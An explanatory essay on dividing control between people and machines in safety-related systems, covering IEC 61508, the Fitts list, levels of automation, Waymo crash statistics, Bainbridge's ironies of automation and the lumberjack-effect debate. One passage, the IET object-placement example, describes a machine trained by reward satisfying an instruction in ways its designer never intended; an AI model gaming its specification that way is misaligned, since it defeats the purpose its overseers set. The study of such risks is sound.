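# How Moving Control from People to Machines Changes Human Work in Safety-Related Systems

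## Dividing control between people and machines

Automation is the transfer of tasks from people to machines. It has gone on for decades in aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and more recently in cars. People usually still watch the machine, set its limits, repair it, or step in when it stops working. Engineers use the term "function allocation" for deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. This decision matters most in safety-related systems, whose failure can raise the risk of death, injury or serious damage, or whose purpose is to lower that risk.

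### A valve that must open

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for safety-related systems that rely on electronics and software. In an overview of the standard, its publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), gives the example of a pressure vessel that could burst. To prevent that, a valve should open within two seconds of the pressure reaching 2.6 bar. Opening the valve at that point is the safety function, which is what the system must do to prevent a hazard or limit the harm. To do this, a sensor measures the pressure, a controller compares the reading with the limit, and the valve lets the pressure out.

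Plant engineers call such an arrangement a trip. When a process has gone past a set limit, the trip brings the plant back to a safe state, in which it can stay without unacceptable risk. An interlock acts earlier by blocking a command from an operator or the control system that could start the trouble. Both descriptions come from *Control systems*, guidance by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

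If an alarm, a handwheel and an operator replace the automatic valve, the safety function stays the same, but a person now performs part of it, so HSE counts that person as part of the safety-related system. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in a hundred, the lowest figure HSE accepts. The IEC's example requires a risk reduction of 150, so the valve may fail to open on roughly one in 150 of the occasions when it should. On HSE's figures, an operator with a handwheel could not achieve this alone, however good the training.

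Human factors is the study of how people's abilities and limits affect the way a system works, and the use of that knowledge in design. It deals with differences such as that between one failure in ten and one in a hundred. For example, HSE advises placing alarms where the operator is looking, making urgent ones easy to tell from the rest, preventing so many from sounding at once that nobody can act on them, and giving each safety alarm a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same.

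### The Fitts list

To choose between the operator and the automatic valve, a designer can start with two questions from *Function Allocation* (2025), a paper from the Idaho National Laboratory. Must the whole system be automatic, for instance for safety reasons, and can it be? If the answer to either question is no, someone has to divide the work between people and machines.

The best-known method for dividing control between people and machines dates from 1951, when the US National Research Council published a study of how to design a future system for air navigation and traffic control. One page of the 84-page study, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, compared people with the machines of the day. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints all eleven entries in the comparison, six in favour of people and five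 in favour of machines.

People appeared to be better than machines in their "ability to perceive patterns of light or sound", their "ability to improvise and use flexible procedures" and their "ability to reason inductively" (to draw general conclusions from particular cases). They also appeared better at detecting faint light or sound, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, and exercising judgment. Machines appeared to be better in their "ability to perform repetitive, routine tasks" and their "ability to store information briefly and then to erase it completely". They also appeared better at responding quickly to control signals, applying great force smoothly, reasoning deductively, computing, and doing many different things at once.

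Read literally, the list is a method in which a designer breaks the work into functions, looks each one up, and gives it to whichever side does it better. The machine would open a valve within two seconds every time, and a person would work out why the pressure has risen three times this week, given that one of the sensors may be faulty.

Machines have since taken over much of the human column. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could cite computers that surpassed people under certain circumstances at recognising faces and reading lips, both forms of pattern perception. Machine learning had brought inductive reasoning into computers, and statistical prediction was competing with human judgement. They still thought that the person's part in a highly automated system was to see patterns, reason inductively and improvise. That was a fair description at the time, but the AI of the following fifteen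 years has made it much less secure. None of the five entries in the 1951 machine column has moved to the human column.

Fitts and his co-authors hedged their list by writing that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and they noted that economics, training and the upkeep of skills might also affect the choice between a person and a machine. Later writers criticised the list heavily, and in 1962 Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". But a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions, which de Winter and Dodou cite, found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

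### Levels and stages of automation

A person and a machine can share a task, although the two columns suggest that it goes to one or the other. Even the 1951 study distinguished four arrangements for air traffic control: fully automatic control, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic control in which people perform the critical functions, and human control with good data and displays. These are levels of automation, steps on a scale of how much of a task the machine does without a person.

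Most later work refers to a ten-step scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). That work concerns remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, which an operator could steer directly or leave partly to a computer. Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report to NASA on cockpit automation, reproduces the scale, which is given below in shortened form.

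| Level | Division of the work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer helps with the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
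| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides that the person should know |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job, does it, and decides whether to tell the person |

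The steps are not evenly spaced. The person can affect the action before it happens only up to level 6. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ mainly in how much the person learns about the action afterwards.

Nearly all of the wording is about choosing an action and carrying it out, which leaves out much of what machines do. A radar display, for example, automates work that a lookout once did by eye, but it does not choose an action. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. They wanted the level at every stage to be chosen carefully because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

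The pressure vessel can show how the stages come apart. Imagine a plant in which the trip deals with sudden surges and an operator deals with slow rises in pressure. For the slow rises:

- Gathering information is fully automatic. Sensors read the pressure and temperature all day, and a computer logs the readings.
- Analysis is partly automatic. The software ranks the alarms by urgency and suppresses the "high" alarm once the "high-high" alarm has sounded, but the operator has to find the cause.
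- The decision has only a little automation, at level 3. The computer suggests a remedy, such as cutting the flow into the vessel, and the operator is free to ignore it.
- Action has none. The operator walks to the valve and turns it by hand.

The trip on the same vessel is automatic in all four stages. A single number for the whole plant would hide both facts, as well as where a person is likely to make a mistake. Here the operator no longer reads dials, so cannot misread one, but may still misjudge the cause or turn the wrong valve.

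### Gates and switches

A level of automation describes how much the machine does, but it is less clear about what happens when the person does nothing. The phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" are supposed to help, but writers use them loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives two cases that both pass as "in the loop". One is a worker whom a learning system repeatedly prompts to label examples, and the other is a manager who could, in theory, override a computer's recommendation about whom to hire. The learning system cannot get its labels without the worker, but the hiring system can produce its recommendation whether or not the manager looks at it.

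Baum and Laux propose defining "in the loop" and "on the loop" by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its result without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its result by default, but they can step in to prevent, change or override the process or its result. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

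If a result takes effect only after a person signs off, that person is in the loop, even if signing has become routine. If no signature is required, a person who watches closely and decides not to intervene has made no causal difference to that result. Watching is still useful because the person would have corrected a bad result. The definitions also do not measure how well anyone does the job. A person who clicks "approve" on every request without reading it is in the loop, but Baum and Laux state explicitly that this alone provides no meaningful oversight.

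Baum and Laux regard the step from level 5 to level 6 on the ten-step scale as a change in kind, though the scale shows only a change of degree, because an operator's silence counts as refusal at level 5 and as consent at level 6. In the wording of 2000, which they quote, the computer at level 5 "executes that suggestion if the human approves", while at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". If the operator has fainted, has left the room or is busy with another alarm, the machine does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6 once that time runs out.

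Whether an approval step or a veto is safer depends on whether the danger lies in acting or in failing to act. If the relief valve on the pressure vessel could open only with an operator's approval, the operator's one-in-ten failure rate would become the system's, however fast and reliable the valve was. With a veto, the valve opens even if the operator does nothing, though an operator who misreads the situation can still wrongly keep it shut. An approval step is better protection against a machine restarting while a mechanic is inside it, because the machine stays off if the operator doesn't respond.

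How long a person has to veto the computer's action also matters, since nobody could use a veto that lasted half a second. In the 1978 scale, the computer informs the person in "plenty" of time, while the 2000 version allows a "restricted" time.

Correction need not take place in the moment, however, and Baum and Laux distinguish three timings.

*During operation*, a person watches the automated process live and can correct or stop it at once. This is called synchronous control, and it is what most people mean by supervision.

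*After operation*, a person reviews daily logs or a weekly audit and then adjusts the system. This asynchronous control comes too late to change the decisions under review and can only improve later ones. Control is synchronous if the person can step in before a result takes effect, regardless of how many hours pass. If a company holds back a day's decisions until someone has had the chance to review them, the control is therefore still synchronous, with a delay.

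*Before operation*, a person sets the limits within which the system may act. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control. Ordinary design choices also constrain what a machine does later, but they reserve the term for control that applies to a system already in service, concerns one particular setting in which the system works, and can be revised once people have seen how the system behaves there.

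A single car can combine several forms of control, so whether the driver is in or on the loop depends on the function. In Baum and Laux's example, an automated vehicle asks the driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The vehicle also picks its own route around traffic. The driver can override the route, but the car will follow it if the driver does nothing, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking is over too quickly for anyone to correct it while it happens. If the driver can adjust the braking's sensitivity or the distance at which it triggers, perhaps within legal limits, then the driver has anticipatory control over it. Without such a setting, the driver cannot correct an emergency stop before or during it.

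### What moves the boundary

The most obvious reason for the division of control to change is that machines improve. Johnson describes modern airliners as designed to automate almost every possible function in normal flight, often with gains in fuel efficiency and navigation accuracy. Pilots were left mostly with abnormal situations, because the autoflight systems Johnson describes had programmed responses to only a few likely emergencies, such as the loss of an engine. Researchers were already working on flight controls that could also cope with faults and damage, which would shift some of the pilots' remaining work to automation.

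Whether a task is automated depends on what people want as well as what machines can do. De Winter and Dodou name precision, power, speed and cost as the main forces behind automation. Speed is the hardest to dispute. If a valve must open within two seconds, or a car must brake in less, requiring a person to decide means the decision will often come too late. Cost is easier to dispute, since a machine that saves an operator's wages may need technicians, spare parts and training that the operator did not.

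Another motive is to get people out of danger, which was much of the reason for studying undersea vehicles in the 1970s. Divers were working near the human body's depth limits, and many died in the North Sea. A crewed submersible protected its occupants but needed a pressure hull and life support, which a remotely controlled vehicle did not. Safety and cost therefore both favoured moving the person to the surface. The vehicles of the time could not work alone, so they still needed an operator on the ship. Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes that operator's job, which was to supervise a machine that did some of the work by itself.

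## Whether less supervision means fewer human-factors problems

Moving the operator from a submersible to the ship took a person out of danger. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, raises and rejects the natural expectation that having fewer people watch and correct a machine also leaves fewer human mistakes to worry about. Few engineers would defend this expectation explicitly, but people still act on it out of habit. According to the European Union Agency for Railways, automation too often comes into service "in a vacuum", without proper thought for the people and organisations around it.

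Spelled out, the reasoning has three premises:

1. Human error contributes to accidents.
2. Giving a task to a machine removes the human contribution to that task.
3. The tasks left to people become no harder.

The conclusion is that cutting supervision cuts human-factors problems in proportion.

Hardly anyone disputes that human error contributes to accidents, and HSE assumes it in its failure rates for operators. IET agrees that investigators have attributed many accidents to human error, but says the people involved could not adapt quickly enough to unexpected conditions. In a mostly automatic plant, the machine often hands over to the operator in those conditions. Some of the recorded errors may therefore come from how designers divided the work between people and machines, and more automation would not necessarily remove them.

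### The record of driverless cars

The best evidence for the argument comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes comparisons of its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent.

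The types of crash also fit the idea that human lapses were to blame. Human drivers would have had 72 single-vehicle crashes with an injury over that distance, and Waymo's cars had two. At intersections the numbers were 404 and 15. Front-to-rear collisions fell by only 48% and make up about half of the injury crashes that remain. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its total includes those in which a person drove into the back of one of its cars.

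Crashes per mile alone do not give a fair comparison, because Waymo must report even minor contact to the US road safety regulator, while many human drivers report nothing. Waymo therefore starts from police records and raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to police. Its human figures cover only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) used benchmarks matched in this way in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles.

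Without the allowance for unreported crashes, which could bias the comparison in Waymo's favor, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer.

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, addressed the reporting problem by filtering the crash reports of Waymo and other companies instead of adjusting the human figures. It kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, almost the same as the company's own figure. The rate of all police-reportable crashes was 68% lower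 overall, but it varied by city. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Both comparisons depend on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily, and they share some gaps. The human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. None of its cities has much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data also omit vehicles that made no contact.

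The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Waymo's benchmark covers everyone who drives in the area, including people who are drunk, exhausted or in old cars with few safety features. Sober, attentive drivers in new cars would be a stricter benchmark, but Waymo says the mileage figures for that comparison are not readily available. These gaps could make the true reduction larger or smaller than 82%, but they seem unlikely to turn it into an increase.

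IIHS also gives a reason to think that supervision itself causes problems. Many people own cars with partial automation, which need a driver to stay alert and ready to take over at all times. The monotony of watching can tire these drivers, and many of them trust the system too much. At least some human-factors problems disappear when a car never needs supervision, and any criticism of the argument has to allow for that.

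Still, the figures compare driverless cars with ordinary drivers. To test the argument directly, researchers would have to run the same automated cars with more and less supervision and count the human-factors problems in each case. IIHS found 25 police-reportable crashes of Waymo cars under human supervision, but its published rate uses only the 64 crashes in driverless operation. Both studies count crashes, which may or may not rise and fall with the human-factors problems behind them.

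### Where the human contribution goes

IET argues that people still contribute even when a machine does the whole of a task. As machines become more capable, the boundary between human and machine behaviour may shift, changing what people do. IET expects this is more likely to change the point at which engineers have to address human factors than to reduce the number of issues. For example, risks may move from operation to development, where they go unnoticed and become "baked in" to the AI model.

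IET gives a small example of how this can happen. Someone tells a worker that a task is complete "when the object is placed in this area". The instruction does not rule out dropping the object from a height, standing it upside down or putting it on a colleague's hand. A worker fills in these gaps unprompted because they share an understanding of the world with the person giving the instruction. A machine that learns the task by trial and error, with a reward for success, may satisfy the instruction in a way its designer never imagined.

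The worker had been contributing something that nobody had written down. Once the worker is gone, a designer has to notice that contribution and include it in the specification. Overlooking it is a human error, which may happen a year before anything goes wrong. IET suggests having colleagues check the specification for other possible interpretations. Its example fits a system trained only on data about its own task. Newer models trained on vast amounts of text apply far more general knowledge to a vague instruction, but someone still has to check whether they interpret it as intended.

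People also contribute more than errors. IET credits them with a "relatively good track record" of responding to dangerous situations in time. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, go further and argue that systems mostly work because people adjust what they do to make up for flaws in the design. In their view, the variability that engineers try to remove lets people make up for the differences between work as a designer imagines it and work as it is. They mention the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots did not know about software that could push the nose down and so could not prepare for it.

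Accident records understate how much operators contribute to safety because they include mistakes that led to crashes but usually omit corrections that prevented crashes. Someone who relied only on these records would overestimate the benefit of removing the operator.

IET's claim is the considered opinion of a working group of engineers. The group gives no count of human-factors issues before and after automation, and it acknowledges that many of the issues are not yet completely known. The claim is still enough to refute the premise that automation removes the human contribution, because that takes only one clear route by which human error gets back in. It does not show that the total number of issues stays the same. Waymo's designers have surely made mistakes, but on the evidence so far those mistakes have injured far fewer people per mile than the mistakes of the drivers they replaced.

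### What the designer leaves behind

The best-known critic of the premise that people's remaining tasks become no harder is Lisanne Bainbridge, who was a psychologist at University College London and studied how operators control industrial processes. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she criticized designers who think of operators as unreliable and inefficient and therefore try to get rid of them.

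Designers are human too, and Bainbridge says their errors can be a major source of operating problems, though she gives no figures. People who had collected data on these errors were reluctant to publish them because the numbers were so hard to interpret.

The designer also automates only the tasks they can work out how to automate, and leaves the rest to the operator. These remaining tasks can be an arbitrary collection, since nobody chose them because people do them well, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them. In an automated plant, they are mostly watching the machine and stepping in when it goes wrong.

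Stepping in is hard because, when the operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process and it needs unusual actions. Bainbridge argues that the operator should then be more skilled and less busy than average. But an operator who has spent months watching is out of practice and knows little about what the plant has been doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this.

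Monitoring an automated plant is difficult because people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Managers may require operators to keep a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observes that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a control system keeps adjusting for a slow leak, the readings look normal until the system can adjust no further, and the operator then has to deal with the problem at its worst.

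A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person. The operator cannot follow those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge asks how the operator can know which decisions to accept if human judgement was not good enough to make them. She concludes that the operator's monitoring task is impossible.

This is the weakest step in Bainbridge's argument, because judging a result is often easier than producing it. A passenger who has never learned to drive can still see that the car is heading for a wall. The argument is stronger when the correct behaviour is complicated, as in a batch process whose temperature and pressure should follow a particular path over several hours. The operator then needs special training or displays to know what normal looks like.

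Checking a computer's decisions takes effort even when it is possible. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer gave them extra work.

The job can become unpleasant as well as difficult. Bainbridge describes work that is "very boring but very responsible", with no opportunity to acquire or keep the qualities the responsibility requires. She knew of one automated plant where night-shift operators switched the process to manual unless a manager was there.

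Her last irony is the hardest to reconcile with the argument that less supervision means fewer human-factors problems. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get almost no practice on the job. If so, cutting an operator's interventions from one a day to one a year could increase the human-factors work.

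Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning, supported by a few studies of the time. It concerns systems that still rely on a person when something goes wrong, though she did not think they all should. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommends doing it automatically. Where a failure develops within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the process. The difficulty is greatest for systems such as an aircraft in flight, which has to be kept stable and cannot simply stop. IET likewise calls for training in abnormal conditions where the system cannot reach a safe state by itself. The premise that people's remaining tasks become no harder is therefore least plausible for an airliner and more plausible for a car that can park itself and wait, at least for the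 people inside.

### Substitution and transformation

The argument assumes that a job is a set of separate tasks, and that a designer can give one to a machine without changing the others. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) reject this assumption. "MABA-MABA", from "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for lists like that of Fitts. They argue that dividing tasks by comparing strengths cannot work because automation "transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines". They would rather ask how to make people and automation work well together.

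Hollnagel and Dekker take an example of such a transformation from a 1996 study by Cook and Woods. Anaesthetic teams had received new technology for monitoring patients during heart operations, while a machine pumped the patients' blood. To see rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams had to set up the equipment afresh before each operation. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a particular window and called that window up on the screen. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had to build it every time. A table of who does what would list monitoring the patient as the machine's task and might omit this new setup work.

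de Winter and Dodou defend the older approach. They treat the Fitts list as a scientific theory that explains which tasks people have handed to machines, and they do not think anyone should judge it as a recipe for designers. Taken that way, it does well. In aviation, robotics and driving, machines have generally taken over routine control and the collection of data, while people have kept diagnosis and planning. De Winter and Dodou consider the list a good approximation because it captures the main regularity, that people automate what machines do better, in eleven short statements. It leaves out fatigue, motivation, culture and much else, but they think a model that tried to include everything would be no better as science.

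They also object on practical grounds that theories about cooperation between people and machines may help an engineer see what to think about, but do not settle whether to automate a particular function. For example, an engineer who is advised to make people and machines cooperate still has to decide whether a pressure vessel's valve will open by itself.

De Winter and Dodou add that the critics have been unfair to the 1951 report, which contained many of the later warnings. Fitts and his co-authors urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown. They foresaw that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill in flying by hand, and they wanted human tasks to be active so that people would stay alert.

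This defence supports the list but not the argument. The list predicts which tasks will go to machines, but de Winter and Dodou accept that it does not model whether the remaining tasks get harder. The warnings in the 1951 report count against the premise that they get no harder. One could accept the list as a rough guide to what machines will take over and still agree with Dekker and Woods about what happens to people afterwards.

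Dekker and Woods's own thesis is hard to test. If automation can change work in any number of unexpected ways, it is unclear what finding would count against it. De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, raise this objection to systems thinking in general, which they fear leads to a place where "everything relates to everything and nothing is empirically testable". They also expect the familiar worry that operators lose track of events to matter less as AI becomes an aid that enriches people's thinking. That could help with Bainbridge's problem of the operator who takes over without knowing the current situation, if the machine can brief the operator well in a few seconds. De Winter and Eisma present no data on whether it does.

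### Errors, issues and accidents

Much of the argument's appeal comes from treating three quantities as one. The first is the number of human errors, the times when someone does the wrong thing or fails to do the right one. The second is the number of human-factors issues, the features of the work that make errors likely or hard to recover from and that somebody has to manage. The third is the accident rate, the harm per mile, per year or per use.

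The pressure vessel from the previous section can show them changing separately. Suppose that, across many plants, the pressure in such vessels reaches the limit 300 times. As before, an operator with a handwheel fails one time in ten, and an automatic valve fails one time in 150. The issues in the table are examples, and an engineer could easily add to either column.

| | Operator with a handwheel | Automatic valve |
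|---|---|---|
| Operator's failures to open the valve | 30 | 0 |
| Times the pressure stays too high | 30 | 2 |
| Issues to manage | Can the operator see and hear the alarm? Do too many alarms sound at once? Is the written response clear? Does the operator practise it? | Did someone enter the right pressure limit? Do technicians test the sensor? Do they reconnect the valve after a test? Would anyone notice that it had failed, and know what to do? |

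The automatic valve is safer, with a fifteenth of the dangerous failures, and the operator no longer makes errors at the valve. But the plant has about as many human-factors issues as before, and they now concern technicians and engineers more than the operator. Technicians' and engineers' errors do not appear in the first row, though one could have caused either of the two remaining failures. If managers stopped managing these issues because of the improvement, the valve's failure rate would soon rise above one in 150.

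Waymo's figures measure its crash rate well, and having no driver eliminates driver errors. But the figures do not measure how many human-factors problems the company has to manage, because they leave out problems that do not end in a collision. A car that stops at a dead traffic light and hits nothing, for example, adds miles to Waymo's record but no crashes. In December 2025, a major power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars struggling with dead traffic lights. An expert in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune said the likely cause of the chaos was an "operational management failure", not a flaw in the software.

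Accidents can also increase even as the number of operator errors drops to zero, if a machine fails in situations that a person would have handled.

Some issues are also more serious than others, so a system with fewer issues can still be more dangerous. A driver who falls asleep endangers the people around one car, while a mistaken assumption in software shared by thousands of cars can cause the same failure in many of them on the same day. The average crash rate over past miles gives little warning of such a failure if the conditions that trigger it have not yet occurred.

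## Monitoring a machine that rarely fails

Most of the work of supervising an automated process is monitoring, which means comparing what the machine is doing with what it should be doing, to notice a difference in time to act. The operator of a pressure vessel watches the readings, and the driver of a partly automated car watches the road and how the car responds to it. Monitoring is harder in one respect than answering alarms or driverless cars' requests for help from remote staff, because nothing tells the person when to look.

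Researchers distinguish four problems in monitoring that people often put down to inattention: the vigilance decrement, complacency, automation bias and loss of situation awareness. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Four ways to miss a failure

The longer people watch for rare signals, the smaller the share they detect, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, demonstrated it in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force was worried that radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing contacts. He had people watch a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one step every second. Twelve times each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the watcher had to press a key. In a two-hour session, the watchers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour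 and about a quarter or more in each later half-hour.

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Some think a monotonous task gives people too little stimulation to stay alert, so their minds wander. Others think continuous watching is hard work and uses up attention faster than people can recover it. The first explanation suggests giving watchers more to do, and the second suggests giving them breaks. The operator of a reliable plant may wait months for a signal, whereas Mackworth's watchers had 24 an hour.

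Complacency is checking a machine too rarely because one expects it to keep working. It occurs mainly when people have other tasks. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had participants steer and manage fuel by hand in a simplified flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Participants had to catch any faults the system missed. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. The first group caught about a third of the faults the system missed, and the second caught about four-fifths. The difference disappeared when participants had only the gauges to watch.

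A more reliable machine gets less attention, probably because each check is less likely to reveal a failure. Suppose an operator glances at a display every ten seconds. If the automation fails once in 100 hours, the operator makes 36,000 glances for each failure. If it fails once in 10,000 hours, the operator makes 3.6 million. Someone with other work to do has good reason to look at the more reliable machine less often.

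The more reliable plant can still be safer. Suppose its operator catches only 30% of failures, while the operator of the less reliable plant catches 90%. Over a million hours, the more reliable plant has 100 failures and its operator misses 70. The less reliable plant has 10,000 failures and its operator misses 1,000. But a designer who improves the machine and assumes the operator will still catch 90% of failures would wrongly expect 10 missed failures instead of 70.

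Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of weighing the evidence oneself. It can cause errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine has raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's bad advice. For example, an operator might see on a gauge that the pressure has passed the limit but do nothing because the alarm is silent. A complacent operator would not have looked at the gauge. Reliability also makes automation bias worse, because the more often the computer is right, the more often a disagreement turns out to be the operator's mistake, and the more sensible it seems to defer.

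Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. Mica Endsley, an engineer whose definition many researchers use, divides it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. An operator can read every gauge correctly and still not understand the situation, for example when a control system masks a slow leak. People tend to remember their own choices better than choices someone else made for them, so an operator who no longer chooses the actions may lose track of the process even while watching it.

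Neville Stanton, a human factors engineer, treats situation awareness as a property of the whole system of people and equipment, not just of the operator. In a 2026 talk for EEMUA, an association of companies that use engineering equipment, he argued that high levels of automation can leave operators with too little to do in normal operation and too much in a crisis.

### The dispute over degree of automation

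If these mechanisms matter in practice, more automation should improve results while the machine works and worsen them when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

The main evidence for it is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the machine did more within a stage of the task or took over a later stage, such as choosing the action. They ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated how strongly the degree of automation correlated with the results, on a scale from −1 to 1.

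| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The trade-off looked steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments in the meta-analysis that covered this change, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is based on very little data.

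An experiment on weapon release gives some further support for keeping people involved in the action. In the partial automation condition of *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system perormance* (2014), the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation.

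Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that such results carry over to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two of the four tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots, and the other two tested military personnel on tasks outside their expertise or only partly within it. Of the four, only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no significant effect of the degree of automation.

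In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then looked for the trade-off among professionals. Eight licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear plant followed operating procedures on a computer that automated the steps to four different degrees. During the work, a pressure relief valve stuck open. More automation neither worsened the crews' handling of the failure nor reduced their workload. Their situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

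Three of the four people who replied had worked on the meta-analysis. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) objected that the valve had failed, not the computer helping the crews. A computer that keeps helping during a fault could well make the fault easier to manage. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it could not show whether gains in normal running led to losses after a failure.

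The objection about the valve depends on what counts as a failure of automation. The stuck valve prevented the computer from continuing its procedure, which may look to a crew much like a computer that has stopped working. Skraaning and Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that definitions can be too narrow or too broad, and they use three aviation events to challenge narrow ones. They are right that automation often fails because of something outside it. But their crews did not have to notice that the computer was giving wrong advice, the task that complacency and automation bias should impair most.

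The experiment is weaker in how it measured situation awareness. After each scenario, the crews rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' answers. Wickens and colleagues replied that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Researchers more commonly freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask operators for current values, though this interrupts the work. The meta-analysis also measured awareness loosely, since it counted some errors, such as following bad advice, as signs of poor awareness.

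The crews reported more trouble from being out of touch with the process as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought these reports deserved more weight and suspected that eight crews were too few to reveal a difference in performance. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios and still found no significant effect on response time or task performance, which makes a large effect in that setting less likely.

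Expertise could explain the different results, because licensed operators understand the plant better than students with a few hours' training. But the task, the type of failure and the measures also differed, so nobody can tell how much expertise contributed. There is reasonable evidence for the lumberjack effect in novices doing fairly simple tasks, but it is still unclear whether the effect holds for experts in a real control room.

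A better test would let licensed crews work with a reliable computer for long enough to start trusting it. The computer itself would then fail once without warning, for example by reporting an open valve as closed. The researchers would measure the crews' performance before and after the failure and ask them about current readings during it. Only the first failure would count, because people who have just seen one tend to look out for the next. Each crew would therefore provide one useful failure, so the test would need far more than eight crews and would be expensive.

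Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) studied workload in a simulated nuclear emergency in which each participant used a computer-based procedure at two levels of automation. They note that automation may lower workload but may also reduce situation awareness and lead people to trust it too much or too little. Lower workload alone would therefore not show that operators were monitoring well.

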